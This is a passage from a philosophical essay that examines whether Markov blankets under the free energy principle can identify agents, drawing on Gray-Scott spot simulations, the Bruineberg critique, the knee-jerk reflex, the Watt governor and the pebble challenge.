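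The most direct reply to the sunlit wall example changes what counts as the boundary. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) grants that the critics' derivations are largely correct and that the version of the principle based on states is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on paths avoids the problem. In the path version that Friston and colleagues later developed, an observer conditions on the whole history of the sensory and active states. Someone who has the wall's full temperature record already knows that it was hot an hour ago, so she learns nothing more about the garden from the warmth of the room. If the garden and the room influence each other only through the wall, we can again infer that the wall screens one off from the other. But the boundary is now the wall's complete history, and in the same way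 a researcher can't measure a cell's boundary by measuring its membrane at one moment.

### A test on self-replicating chemical spots

None of this settles whether a particular thing with a visible edge has a blanket. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, looked for one in a simulation of two chemicals that react as they spread across a surface:

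∂u/∂t = D₁∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = D₂∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The terms with ∇² describe diffusion. A steady supply replenishes the first chemical, u. The second, v, converts u into more v and also decays. In 1993 Pearson showed that this system, the Gray–Scott model, produces spots of v that grow, lengthen and divide. Crowded spots use up each other's supply of u, and some die. The simulation is hard to dismiss as a small system, because it follows both concentrations at 1,024 × 1,024 points and so has more than two million variables. Each variable interacts only with its surroundings.

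To find each spot's edge, Pearson's program first separates points with a high concentration of v from the background. It marks the peaks, then draws a line between neighbouring spots as a watershed divides two valleys. Finally, it merges regions that overlap so much that they must be one spot. A typical spot has a radius of about 21 pixels. The interior state is the average of v in the spot's core, and the exterior state is the average of v in a ring 24 pixels wide just outside the edge. Pearson takes the blanket to be the flux, which is the net amount of each chemical that diffuses across the edge.

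Pearson tests three conditions from Friston. The first is that the blanket should change slowly compared with the states it separates. A spot moves only about 3 per cent of its radius in the time the background takes to relax, which is encouraging. But the flux changes more slowly than the interior and at about the same rate as the exterior, so he leaves the strict condition unresolved. The second is that the boundary should have distinct inward and outward channels. In all of the roughly 96,000 observations of spots, u flowed in and v flowed out. Pearson gives this result little weight because the program defines a spot as a place with a lot of v. Such places have little u, so diffusion would almost inevitably carry u in and v out.

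The third condition is screening. The correlation between interior and exterior is −0.240, and it shrinks to −0.190 after conditioning on flux, which removes about 38 per cent of the variance they share. Correlation can miss nonlinear dependence, so Pearson also estimated mutual information, which is zero only if two variables are independent. Without conditioning, it was 0.075 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Conditioning on flux raised it to 0.130, while conditioning instead on the concentrations of u and v at the edge lowered it by about a fifth, to 0.061. For normally distributed variables, these three values would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.37, 0.48 and 0.34.

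Conditioning on a boundary can increase the dependence between inside and outside if the boundary is a collider, meaning a common effect of both. Diffusive flux is a collider because it depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides of the edge. Once the flux is fixed, a higher concentration on one side must go with a higher concentration on the other, just as fixing the sum of two independent causes made them dependent. The concentration at the edge is a state of the system rather than a difference between two states, and conditioning on it lowered the dependence, as Pearson's explanation predicts. The linear result fits this explanation less well, because conditioning on flux reduced the correlation. But that test combined the two nearly identical fluxes into one number, and regressing on both separately gave a larger correlation.

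Conditioning on concentration left about four-fifths of the dependence in place. This result is more damaging than the one for flux, because a defender could fairly object that flux was a poor choice of blanket. The failure does not seem to come from how the program draws the spots. When Pearson identified them with a fixed threshold instead of watersheds, conditioning on flux again raised the dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. The exception was a subset of touching pairs that he had to split, where conditioning on flux removed most of an already small dependence. Crowding and a spot's stage of life did not explain the result either.

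### A thicker boundary

Pearson then asked how much of a spot's surroundings an observer would have to know before the spot's interior gave no further information about what lay beyond them. He conditioned on the flux and on a band around each spot, and measured the dependence between the interior and a ring outside the band. As a control, he repeated the measurement with discs of the same size placed where there were no spots.

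| Dependence in nats | No band, only flux | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band | 40-pixel band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Empty discs | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

Values at or below zero are noise in the estimate. The first figure for spots is higher than the earlier 0.130 because Pearson calculated the exterior from rings that follow the spot's outline. A band about one radius thick screens a spot, which supports the defenders' expectation that systems with local interactions have blankets of some thickness. But a thinner band is enough to screen an empty patch, and the spots differ only in that their influence reaches about 8 pixels further.

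Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, treating the exterior as the hidden cause, the flux as the observation and the interior as the carrier of a belief. The free energy rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards, a pattern that might suggest inference. A much cruder measure, the squared difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.934 over 689 divisions. The model's equations contain no terms for an interior, an exterior or a flux. A researcher can therefore compute a free energy that rises and falls in this way for something that fails the screening test and has no machinery for inference.

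Pearson qualifies these results. The interior and exterior states are single averages. Discarding detail about them can only hide dependence, not create it, as long as the outlines themselves do not depend on those averages. Discarding detail about the boundary can create dependence, so a complete description of the edge might screen better than the two numbers used. The dynamics are deterministic, whereas Friston's derivation assumes noise. Pearson tests the boundary at a single instant, so the results do not apply to the version based on histories. They come from one setting of one model, reported in a single-author preprint, and Pearson used the AI model Claude extensively for the code, analysis and drafting. He has published the code, so others can check the numbers. The study is good evidence that a visible edge, local interactions and a large system do not together ensure a thin blanket,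 but it does not show how often cells have one.

### What this means for identifying agents

If a Markov blanket has to be a thin boundary that screens off the inside from the outside at each moment, then things with obvious edges can lack one. A bacterium's membrane, for example, might leave most of the dependence between inside and outside in place. A biologist who found this would have no reason to conclude that the bacterium had stopped swimming towards food, because the screening test doesn't measure what the bacterium does when its food moves.

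If approximate or thick boundaries are enough, too many things qualify. *On Bayesian Mechanics* holds that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets, and Pearson's empty discs have them too. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) points out that even within one system, the number of blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components. There are about 3.5 billion ways to sort 20 components into inside, boundary and outside. Only some of these divisions will screen the inside from the outside, but anyone searching for agents would still need a reason to prefer one of those to the rest.

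A defender can answer that a blanket was meant only as a necessary condition, and that further conditions pick out the agents. That is consistent with the evidence if the blanket may be thick or approximate, or may consist of a history. But then the blanket does very little to distinguish agents from other systems. A band around a spot and a band around an empty patch both qualify, so something other than the blanket must make one of them a candidate for agency.

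## Whether the boundary belongs to the system or to the model

The boundaries of Pearson's empty patches exist because he chose where to put them, whereas a cell has its membrane whether or not anyone studies it. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) argues that writers on the free energy principle confuse these two kinds of boundary. The 35 commentaries published in response take many different positions on the article.

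### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues call the original concept a Pearl blanket. It is a property of a network that a researcher has drawn, and it reduces the computation needed to estimate the network's variables. One of their example networks has 18 hidden variables and 2 observed ones. A program that estimates one of the hidden variables by a standard approximation would otherwise have to average over the other 17. If that variable's blanket contains 6 of them, the program can ignore the remaining 11. Nobody who runs such a program thinks those 6 variables are a physical boundary around the one being estimated.

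A Friston blanket is a boundary in the world, across which an agent senses and acts. Bruineberg and colleagues trace this use to papers by Friston and others from 2012 onwards, and show how easily an author can slip from using the blanket to describe a system to treating it as a real boundary. Micah Allen and Friston, for example, wrote in 2018 that the boundary of a system "can be described as a Markov blanket". On the next page they equated the blanket with the boundary itself, writing that a system exists only as long as it conserves its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". In a 2019 paper, Ramstead and others say that they are "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries", but later describe "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens", which seems to make the boundary the researchers' choice rather than the organism's.

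A Markov blanket in a model may not be a boundary in the system itself, because its location depends partly on the researcher's choices. Blankets are defined by conditional independence between variables, and the researcher chooses the variables. She also chooses the network, usually by looking for the simplest one that fits her data. If the data come from a brain scanner that averages over many neurons, no blanket in her model will surround a single neuron. To conclude that a blanket marks the edge of an agent, she has to assume that the divisions in her network match real divisions in the world and that what lies inside the blanket is an agent, neither of which follows from the mathematics.

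Bruineberg and colleagues find the same gap in Friston's simulation of 128 particles. Friston located the blanket using a table of the electrochemical influences between particles, but left out the mechanical forces without explaining why. He also decided in advance how many particles would count as internal. Another researcher could make different choices and get a different blanket from the same particles.

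"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" concludes that defenders face a dilemma. A blanket used only as a statistical tool is sound but reveals little about where agents end. Treating it as a real boundary requires further premises about what exists, and the claim then depends mostly on those premises. The paper therefore separates two research programmes. In "inference with a model", a scientist uses a network to learn about something she can't observe directly, and she may also suppose that an animal's brain does the same. In "inference within a model", one part of the network is supposed to be an agent that infers the state of another part. Only the second programme could show what an agent is, and the success of the first is no evidence for the second.

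### A knock on the knee

Bruineberg and colleagues represent the knee-jerk reflex, in which a doctor taps a patient below the kneecap with a hammer and the lower leg kicks, as a network with seven variables. The doctor's intention leads to the hammer blow, which excites neurons in the patient's spine. The patient's intention leads to a motor command from the cortex, which acts on the same spinal neurons. These neurons make the leg move, but a push from somebody else could also move it.

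Under Pearl's rule, any variable or group of variables in this network has a blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Bruineberg and colleagues discuss the first two choices in the table, and the third follows from the same rule.

| Chosen as internal | Blanket | External |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical command | patient's intention, hammer blow, spinal neurons | doctor's intention, leg movement, push |
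| Spinal neurons | hammer blow, cortical command, leg movement, push | doctor's intention, patient's intention |
| Patient's intention, cortical command and spinal neurons | hammer blow, leg movement, push | doctor's intention |

In the first row, the hammer blow is in the blanket only because it shares an effect with the cortical command. Under Friston's 2013 rule, a blanket variable is sensory if external states influence it directly. The doctor's intention influences the hammer, so the hammer becomes a sensory state of the patient's cortex, even though no arrow leads from the hammer to the cortex. In the particle simulation, however, Friston put the other parents of a child among the active states, which would make the doctor's hammer something the patient's cortex acts with. The four prohibited influences don't rule out classifying the hammer as sensory, because the network then contains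 none of them.

In the second row, the patient's intention falls outside the boundary, along with the doctor's, and her own motor command becomes something her spinal neurons sense. Bruineberg and colleagues ask whether these neurons are supposed to infer what the doctor intends. The third row looks much more sensible, apart from the push, but we get it only if we first decide that the patient is the unit of interest.

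The boundary also moves if we describe the same events more finely. The hammer hits a tendon, which stretches the thigh muscle, and a nerve carries a signal from the muscle to the spine. If we add this nerve signal to the network as a variable between the hammer and the spinal neurons, it replaces the hammer in the second and third blankets. The hammer becomes external, although nothing about the patient has changed. Bruineberg and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Anderson's point that the boundary can keep moving inward, to the chemicals at the nearest synapse and then to the ions at the last gate, because there is always a cause closer to the brain.

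*Good theoretical debate, but insufficient proof of concept* (2022), one of the commentaries, agrees with the theoretical discussion but objects that the example reflects too little clinical knowledge to count against Friston blankets. More accurate physiology would change the network, but the difficulty with the hammer arises whenever something inside the patient and something outside her act on the same variable, as with any muscle that both she and the doctor can move.

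### The Markov blanket trick

In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) make the broader complaint that the free energy principle is just a way of using Markov blankets to extend Bayesian inference to every domain, so its generality comes from the formalism.

Five water tanks in a row illustrate how this might work. Each tank drains into the next, and rain adds a little noise to each. Someone who has the full record of the third tank's level learns nothing more about the first tank from the fifth. The third tank is therefore a blanket, and the fifth tank's level, which tends to follow the first's after a delay, can be read as an estimate of it. If we want to treat the third tank as the estimator instead, we can make the second one the blanket. The tanks behave the same way under either description. We chose the partition, after looking at how the water flows, to fit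 the inference we wanted to describe.

Raja and colleagues also argue that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. One might think so because, in the house example from the derivation, the room's encoded belief about the garden was correct on average by definition, so we can't credit the room with getting it right.

*One person's modus ponens* (2022), a comment on the paper, accepts that the argument is valid but rejects one of its premises, and argues that more recent work on the principle supports a convincing reply. The version based on whole trajectories answers some of the mathematical objections to blankets, but it also makes the trick easier, because the row of tanks now meets the condition by construction.

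The accusation would no longer be convincing if researchers fixed the partition before looking at the behaviour, and if the claim could then turn out to be false. An easy partial test would be to hold the third tank at a constant level with a pump and empty the first. If the fifth tank's level then fell, there would have to be a hidden pipe, and the third tank would not be a boundary. This tests whether a proposed boundary carries all the influence between two sides, but it doesn't test for inference, because ordinary tanks with no hidden pipe would pass.

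A claim about inference needs to produce a prediction that a plainer description wouldn't. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) proposes this as the test of whether a system has a model of its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues give an example that comes close, a 2019 study of vision by Thomas Parr and others. The researchers recorded people's eye movements and the magnetic fields of their brains, and used both to choose between several models of how the brain directs the eyes. They scored each model on how well it predicted the recordings, with a penalty for complexity, so a model could score worse than the others. The scores didn't depend on whether anyone thought of a blanket as a physical edge.

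### Realists, instrumentalists and a middle position

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy is among the clearest realists about blankets. In work from 2017 that Bruineberg and colleagues quote, he holds that all perception and thought take place inside the blanket, and that an agent disappears if its blanket breaks down. Kiefer and Hohwy defend a realist position against the critique in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*.

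A realist can fairly point out that we chose to ask about the third tank, but we didn't choose whether there was a hidden pipe. Once a modeller has specified the variables, it is a matter of fact whether one group of them screens off another, and the modeller can be wrong about it. Bruineberg and colleagues are right that blankets are relative to a model, but this doesn't make blankets arbitrary. The realist still has to explain why one set of variables is the right one for finding an agent. The fact that a cell dies when its membrane bursts doesn't quite explain this. It shows that the membrane is real and important, but the evidence that the membrane is also a Markov blanket is weak.

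The philosopher Andy Clark takes the milder view that finding a blanket indicates some real boundary responsible for the independence. He adds that such boundaries can shift over time and that a system can have several at once. This seems right, but if a person has several, we can't use blankets alone to decide which boundary is hers.

An instrumentalist uses Markov blankets as a modelling tool without claiming that they mark real edges. Bruineberg and colleagues accept this use, and they suggest that even Friston's particles could serve as an idealised model of how a boundary might form. They compare this to studies of the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules. *There is no “inference within a model”*, however, argues that nobody can develop an instrumentalist version of that second programme. It also denies that either kind of blanket can settle whether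 the mind stops at the boundary of the brain or includes things outside it, such as a notebook that someone relies on to remember addresses.

Seth and colleagues accept the distinction between the two blankets but think that Bruineberg and colleagues have made it too sharp. A researcher can start with a blanket as a mere tool and then add to the model whatever matters about the boundary. For a cell, this might be how it produces its own membrane, and for a thinking animal, how it interacts with its body and surroundings. The more specific the model is about mechanisms, the more reasonable it is to treat it as a description of the real thing. They draw a similar continuum between being a model and having one. An observer can regard a Watt governor, the spinning device that steadies the speed of a steam engine, as a model of its environment. An animal that generates predictions and corrects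 them is better described as having a model.

This is a believable account of how scientists come to trust a model. But the water tanks and the cell can start at the same point on this continuum, and the cell moves along it because of the biology that the researcher adds. Bruineberg and colleagues would say that these additions therefore do the explaining. Seth and colleagues reply that the additions are part of the explanation, and that the blanket still contributes by specifying the model's boundaries. Both can be right, but that leaves the blanket with a modest part in any account of agency. Bruineberg and colleagues end their reply to the commentaries, *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), by criticising the indiscriminate use of both blankets and the free energy principle.

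### An algorithm that finds objects

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, describes a way for a computer to find Markov blankets without being told where to look. Such a method would greatly weaken the complaint that researchers place blankets where they like. Beck and Ramstead note that most work on the free energy principle assumes a blanket, and that the few methods for finding one search the steady state, where blankets rarely appear.

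Their algorithm takes recordings of many small components over time, which need not be complete. It assumes that the components obey equations of the form

ds/dt = f(s, b) + noise

db/dt = g(s, b, z) + noise

dz/dt = h(b, z) + noise

where s is the environment, b the boundary and z the interior of an object. The environment and the interior never appear in each other's equations, so each responds to the other only through the boundary.

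The algorithm has to infer three things at once. It labels each component at each moment as environment, boundary or interior. It finds a small number of variables that summarise the many components, as temperature and pressure summarise the molecules of a gas. And it estimates the laws that these variables follow. Inferring the labels requires the laws and vice versa, so the algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between them, using each to improve the other. The Bayesian scoring penalises complexity, so among the partitions that fit the data, those with simple overall dynamics score better.

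Because the labels can change, an object can keep its identity while its material is replaced. As a flame travels along a fuse, each stretch of the fuse starts as part of the surroundings, becomes part of the flame, and is then left behind. Friston argued in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, but Beck and Ramstead think this impression comes from tying blankets to fixed components. They report that the algorithm correctly labelled a burning fuse, Newton's cradle (a row of hanging balls that pass a knock from one end to the other), a simulated cell and the Lorenz attractor (a chaotic path generated by three equations). They describe these tests as simple numerical experiments, so the results demonstrate the method but are not yet evidence about real cells.

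They also use boundaries to sort objects into types. Two objects are weakly equivalent if their boundaries have the same steady-state statistics, and strongly equivalent if the paths of their boundaries over time have the same statistics. What is inside the objects makes no difference, so a mechanical thermostat and an electronic one would be of the same type if, as the room warmed and cooled, they switched the heating on and off in the same pattern. If we split the boundary into sensory and active parts, the path statistics also give the probability of each action after each history of observations, which engineers call a policy. The same statistics also give the environment's "policy" towards the object, so a type is relative to an environment.

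Most of the things in the examples, such as a burning fuse and a row of swinging balls, are not agents. The algorithm finds them because they have a compact description. Beck and Ramstead don't claim that they are agents. They write that a blanket indicates a possible partition into two interacting subsystems "and nothing else".

Sorting by type can still fail to pick out a goal-directed system, even though a policy is the sort of thing an agent has. Suppose we build a clockwork copy of the rat in the maze, which always turns left and picks up whatever it finds. As long as the food stays on the left, the boundaries of the two rats could follow the same paths, which would make them strongly equivalent. If we move the food, only the real rat will change direction. Recordings made before the move can't show this difference, because they contain no histories in which the food was on the right.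 Beck and Ramstead could answer that types depend on the environment, and that recordings from both mazes would separate the two rats. They would, but only because moving the food reveals the goal, and we could have moved it without finding a blanket.

The researcher also chooses which components to record and what form the laws may take, and the algorithm is built to favor simple dynamics. Beck and Ramstead say that an ideal method should also produce partitions that largely agree with human intuition. These aims are sensible for a program that looks for objects, but they reflect human interests, and someone with other interests might divide the same recordings differently.

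### Whether it matters who draws the line

If the partition depends on a researcher's interests, then so does any claim about agency that rests on it. This need not be a defect. A physicist measuring the temperature of water chooses which water to measure, a cupful or a bathful, but not what its temperature is. Claims about agency could work the same way. A researcher would choose whether to ask about a liver or the whole person, but whether the chosen system pursues goals would still be a matter of fact.

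A Markov blanket can help us identify agents only if the test for agency can come out negative. Bruineberg and colleagues mention that one can draw a blanket around half a cell as well as around a whole one. If we then treat the half-cell's probable states as its preferred states, as the free energy account allows, it too will appear to seek what it prefers. We would then find an agent wherever we drew the boundary. The problem comes from combining a free choice of boundary with a goal inferred from whatever happens inside it. If we had a standard for goals that didn't depend on the outcome, the free choice would be fairly harmless.

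How much this reliance on our interests matters also depends on what the blanket is for. A neurologist who treats the spinal cord as a unit while studying reflexes needs no further justification. But some philosophers have offered Markov blankets as a precise way to settle where the mind ends without begging the question. That dispute is about whether the notebook belongs inside, and we can draw one blanket that includes it and another that leaves it out. Relying on our interests to choose between them defeats the purpose, because the choice of blanket is what the dispute is about. Philosophers who think that all ascriptions of goals are relative to an observer will be less troubled, though they too need some ascriptions to be better than others.

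Another possibility is that the agent itself draws the boundary. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) proposes that a thinking creature must represent its own boundary as well as the world, because otherwise it couldn't work out what its actions had caused. For example, a patient who sees her leg jerk has to know that the reflex hammer caused it. On this view, the relevant blanket is part of the agent's model of itself and depends on the agent's interests, not an onlooker's. That may well be true of people, and perhaps of rats. But we would have to know that something models itself before looking for this kind of blanket, so we can't use the blanket to find out which things are agents.

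The doctor testing the reflex cares about the spinal neurons, while a football coach would care about the whole leg and the player. Neither has drawn the boundary wrongly. Whether the patient kicked on purpose is a separate question, which the doctor can test by asking her to keep her leg still for the next tap. She will stop if she had been kicking to oblige him, but if the tap caused the kick, her leg will probably jerk anyway.

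## Things that persist without pursuing anything

Suppose that ordinary things do have Markov blankets and that everyone agrees where to draw them. The free energy account could still fail to pick out agents, because many things have a boundary and last a long time without pursuing anything. The rock on the hillside is the simplest example:

1. If having a Markov blanket and persisting were enough for agency, everything that has a blanket and persists would be an agent.
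2. A rock has a Markov blanket and persists.
3. A rock is not an agent.
4. Therefore, having a Markov blanket and persisting is not enough for agency.

The argument is valid, and premise 1 is only a definition of "enough". A defender has to reject premise 2 or 3, or accept the conclusion.

Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) support premise 2 in *Between pebbles and organisms*, where they call the general problem "the pebble challenge". They suggest treating the molecules on a pebble's surface as its sensory states, the molecules next to them as its active states and the rest as its internal states. Pressure and heat reach the interior through the surface, and the pebble releases heat back into its surroundings. The surface shields the active layer from direct outside influence, much as a cell's membrane shields the filaments beneath it. A defender could object that nobody has shown that a pebble's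 surface screens its interior from the outside. But nobody has shown this for a cell's membrane either, so a standard strict enough to exclude the pebble might exclude the cell too.

A more promising approach is to add the condition that the system be far from equilibrium. In a 2007 paper that van Es and Kirchhoff quote, Friston and Stephan say that a plant meets this condition and exchanges matter and energy with its environment, while a stone is largely at equilibrium. This is a real difference, since a plant in a sealed box dies and a stone does not. But a whirlpool below a weir also lasts only as long as water flows through it, and it isn't an agent. Van Es and Kirchhoff add that organisms are only roughly in a steady state, as a butterfly that has just left its cocoon shows.

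Someone could also reject premise 3 and call the rock a very simple agent. This is consistent, but "agent" would then mean little more than "thing", and we would need another word for what the rat in the maze has and the rock lacks.

A thing can even persist because of someone else's agency. Van Es and Kirchhoff describe an egg-and-spoon race, in which the runner keeps the forces on the egg within the narrow range it can survive. If we draw a blanket around the egg, its surprisal stays low only because the runner keeps the egg's sensory states within their usual range.

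### The Watt governor

The Watt governor, which James Watt designed to keep steam engines at a constant speed, is a harder case than a rock because it does more. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, from which two metal balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which closes the steam valve through a linkage. The engine then slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

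The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in 1995 as an example of control without representation. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains his contrast between the governor and a computer, which would control the valve by measuring the flywheel's speed and calculating an adjustment. The governor contains no symbols for the speed or anything else, only parts that push and pull on one another.

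If even this device fits the equations of active inference, then fitting them can't be good evidence of a mind. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, show that it does fit. They start from the standard mechanical equation for the engine:

I · dω/dt = k cos ψ − G

Here ω is the speed of the flywheel, I is its moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in speed), ψ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, and G is the load on the engine. The constant k converts the position of the arms into driving force. When the arms hang lower, cos ψ is larger and the steam drives the engine harder.

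The speed is steady when k cos ψ equals G. The forces on the balls also require the square of the steady speed to be inversely proportional to cos ψ. Together, these conditions make the steady speed inversely proportional to the square root of the load. If the load rises by 20 per cent, the engine settles at a speed about 9 per cent lower. Under this equation, an engine with a fixed valve would keep slowing for as long as the load exceeded the driving force, so the governor prevents most of the slowdown but not all of it.

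Close to the balance angle, ψ₀, the equation simplifies to:

dω/dt = −(k/I) · sin ψ₀ · (ψ − ψ₀)

The engine slows when the arms are above ψ₀ and speeds up when they are below it.

Baltieri and colleagues then describe the same device as an agent that observes the angle of its arms and acts by moving the valve. They give it a generative model in which a hidden state of the engine, x, produces the observed angle and tends to return to ψ₀ at a rate α:

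ψ = x + noise

dx/dt = −α(x − ψ₀) + noise

Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the estimate or the action, free energy is then half the weighted sum of two squared errors. The first error is the difference between the observed angle and the governor's estimate of x, and the second is the difference between the rate at which the estimate changes and the rate at which x changes under the model. Each squared error is weighted by its precision, the inverse of the corresponding noise variance. The governor "perceives" by changing its estimate to reduce free energy and "acts" by changing the angle.

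Two assumptions turn this into the engine's equation. Baltieri and colleagues first make α very large, so that the model expects x to return to ψ₀ almost at once. The estimate then stays at ψ₀ whatever the arms are doing, and only action can reduce the remaining error. (With a small α, the same equations describe an observer that perceives without acting.) They then set the precision of the observations to k/I and the effect of action on the angle to sin ψ₀. The rule for action, a, becomes:

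da/dt = −(k/I) · sin ψ₀ · (ψ − ψ₀)

The right-hand side is identical to that of the engine's equation. We can therefore describe the governor as predicting that its arms will be at ψ₀, finding that they aren't, and acting to make its prediction come true. The match is exact because Baltieri and colleagues chose the constants to produce it. It holds only near the balance angle, and covers the engine's speed but not the motion of the arms.

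### What the rewritten equations show

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the generative model belongs to the observer. Looking for it inside the governor would be a category mistake, because the noise terms represent a scientist's uncertainty and the large α is a scientist's assumption. They compare this to Coulomb's law, which describes the force between two electrons without implying that either electron calculates its distance from the other. In a footnote, they add that we could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

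The precision term illustrates their point. It equals k/I, so fitting a heavier flywheel to the engine lowers the precision, and the governor is then said to "trust its senses" less even though the governor itself hasn't changed.

Baltieri and colleagues also worry that virtually any system can be described as minimising prediction error, in which case the description explains little about cognition. The example shows that a model with terms for perception, prediction and action can fit a device that has no internal model, though a single example can't establish the general claim. They still recommend active inference as a mathematical language that connects control theory, neuroscience and other fields.

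A defender could reply that scientists often have several descriptions of one system and choose the one that predicts best. Steven Byrnes, a critic of the free energy principle, discusses a lizard that moves to warm spots when cold and to cool spots when hot. He prefers to say that the lizard learns from rewards, rather than that it "predicts" a constant body temperature. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, an online post, answers that neither description is the default and that researchers should find out which better predicts the lizard's behaviour. This standard is fair for lizards, but it can't favour active inference for the governor, because near the balance angle the two descriptions share an equation and so make the same predictions about the engine's speed.

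The rewritten equations also give the governor a peculiar goal, the balance angle ψ₀, which changes with the load because cos ψ₀ equals G/k. After the load rises by 20 per cent, the engine runs 9 per cent too slowly for a mill owner who wanted the old speed. But the preferred angle in the model has changed too, so in the model the governor is exactly at its goal. As with the thermostat that settled at 8 degrees, we have inferred the goal from where the system ended up.

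The governor regulates the engine, so it would be an agent if regulation were enough for agency. It is not goal-directed in the stricter sense, because it has only one way to slow the engine down. If a mechanic reconnects the linkage backwards, so that rising arms open the valve, a slight increase in speed lets in more steam, which increases the speed further.

### Limits on the exchange of information

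One proposal defines an agent as something with a Markov blanket that exchanges information with its surroundings at a level between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is meant to exclude rocks, which are too independent of their surroundings, and the upper limit to exclude pure noise, which has no independence.

We can measure the exchange as the mutual information between inside and outside. In the house example, the garden and room temperatures had a correlation of 0.64, or 0.26 nats for normally distributed variables. This is compatible with a perfect blanket, because all the information passes through the wall. The online post *unsupervised agent discovery* argues that all real boundaries leak, and must, because otherwise an agent couldn't learn from its environment. It therefore proposes blankets that hold approximately, with a small amount of mutual information allowed. Allowing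 some leakage is sensible, but learning doesn't require it, because information can reach an agent through its sensory states without bypassing the blanket.

The rock is surprisingly hard to exclude. If the temperature of a small rock has a correlation of 0.9 with that of the air, the rock carries 0.83 nats of information about the air, about three times as much as the room carries about the garden. A healthy person's core temperature carries very little, because her body keeps it steady whatever the weather. Good regulation often reduces the information a variable carries about the outside. We could measure what passes through her eyes instead, but we would be choosing those variables because we already know she is an agent.

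Suppose a measure avoids this problem and gives the rock a low score. The table compares four systems, with the radio's figure chosen for illustration.

| System | Exchange with its surroundings | Highest grade of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | very little | persistence |
| Hibernating ground squirrel | very little for weeks | regulation, and goal-directedness once awake |
| Thermostat | one bit each time it switches the heater | regulation |
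| Digital radio receiver | 128,000 bits a second | persistence |

The squirrel hardly reacts to sounds or touch, but if its burrow gets dangerously cold, its body produces more heat. A lower limit that excludes the thermostat would probably exclude the squirrel for most of the winter, even though the same animal will look for food in spring. An upper limit that excludes the radio might well exclude an alert person too. If we average over a year, both the squirrel and the radio pass. If we measure how much a system could exchange rather than how much it does, the radio passes even when it is switched off.

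Another reason to doubt the proposal is that limits on what crosses a boundary rely on each agent having one definite edge. People exchange so much information with their families, companies and countries that these groups can look like larger agents with people as their parts, and the limits would miss this nesting.

The amount of information also seems to be the wrong thing to measure. The radio converts its signal into sound in the same way regardless of the sound's effects, while the squirrel may need only a few bits of information from its nose to change where it digs.

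### What happens after a blow

A defender can argue that an organism persists in a different sense from a rock because it restores itself. If a hammer breaks the rock, the pieces stay where they fall, but if it breaks a person's arm, the bone heals over several weeks.

The hammer test has to measure recovery rather than survival, because a granite boulder can survive a fall that would kill a climber. The recovery also has to come from the system's own activity. Otherwise, a sun-warmed rock would pass by cooling at night. The free energy derivation contains neither requirement, so the test is an addition to the principle, though a reasonable one.

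With this addition, the criterion detects regulation instead of persistence. It excludes the rock but includes the governor. If someone connects another machine to the engine, the engine slows, the governor's arms drop, the valve opens and the engine recovers most of its speed.

The defender might then require a goal-directed system to recover from many kinds of disturbance. According to *Inference to the Best Prediction*, a commentary on the brain as a control system, the best predictions are those that allow "control and homeostasis under a broad repertoire of perturbations". The governor can cope with only a few disturbances, such as changes in load or steam pressure, and if one of its arms snaps, someone has to mend it. A person can cope with cold, thirst, many infections and a broken arm.

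This separates people from governors, but it doesn't show that people pursue goals. An office building might have a thermostat, a humidifier, sprinklers and a backup generator, and so recover from four kinds of disturbance. Each device makes one fixed response, and each would fail if an electrician crossed its wires. With more devices, the building could recover from more kinds of disturbance, but it still couldn't find another way to keep warm when the heating fails. Requiring a system to repair or produce its own parts, as some theories of life do, would exclude both the building and the governor.

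### Agency by degrees

Another reply is that we shouldn't expect a sharp line. An animal pursues goals as an adult but not as a newly fertilised egg, and nobody can point to the moment when this changes. If agency comes in degrees, a rock might have almost none, a governor a little and a person a great deal. The rock would then be no more a counterexample to the theory than a cold object is to a theory of heat.

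A scale of agency is plausible, but it needs a measure. One candidate is "information length", which Friston used in 2019 to separate inert particles from active ones. Van Es and Kirchhoff explain it roughly as how much a system's internal states vary. A pebble scores low because its inside hardly changes. A shingle beach scores higher because its pebbles respond differently to waves and changes in temperature, and a larger beach scores higher still. Van Es and Kirchhoff suggest that a sufficiently complex non-living system could begin to score like a bacterium. They accept that a grey area is not in itself a fault. The more serious problem is that the scale ranks systems in the wrong order, since adding pebbles to a beach raises its score without bringing it any closer to being an agent.

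A better scale would measure how many changes in the world a system could handle by reaching the same outcome another way. The rock would score zero. The governor adjusts its valve to a new load, but it can't correct for a reversed linkage. The rat can find food that somebody has moved, and perhaps also a way round a blocked passage. Differences on this scale would be related to goals. However, to place a system on it, we first have to specify which outcome counts, and we can't determine that from the system's blanket or its persistence.

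### Whether the principle was ever about agency

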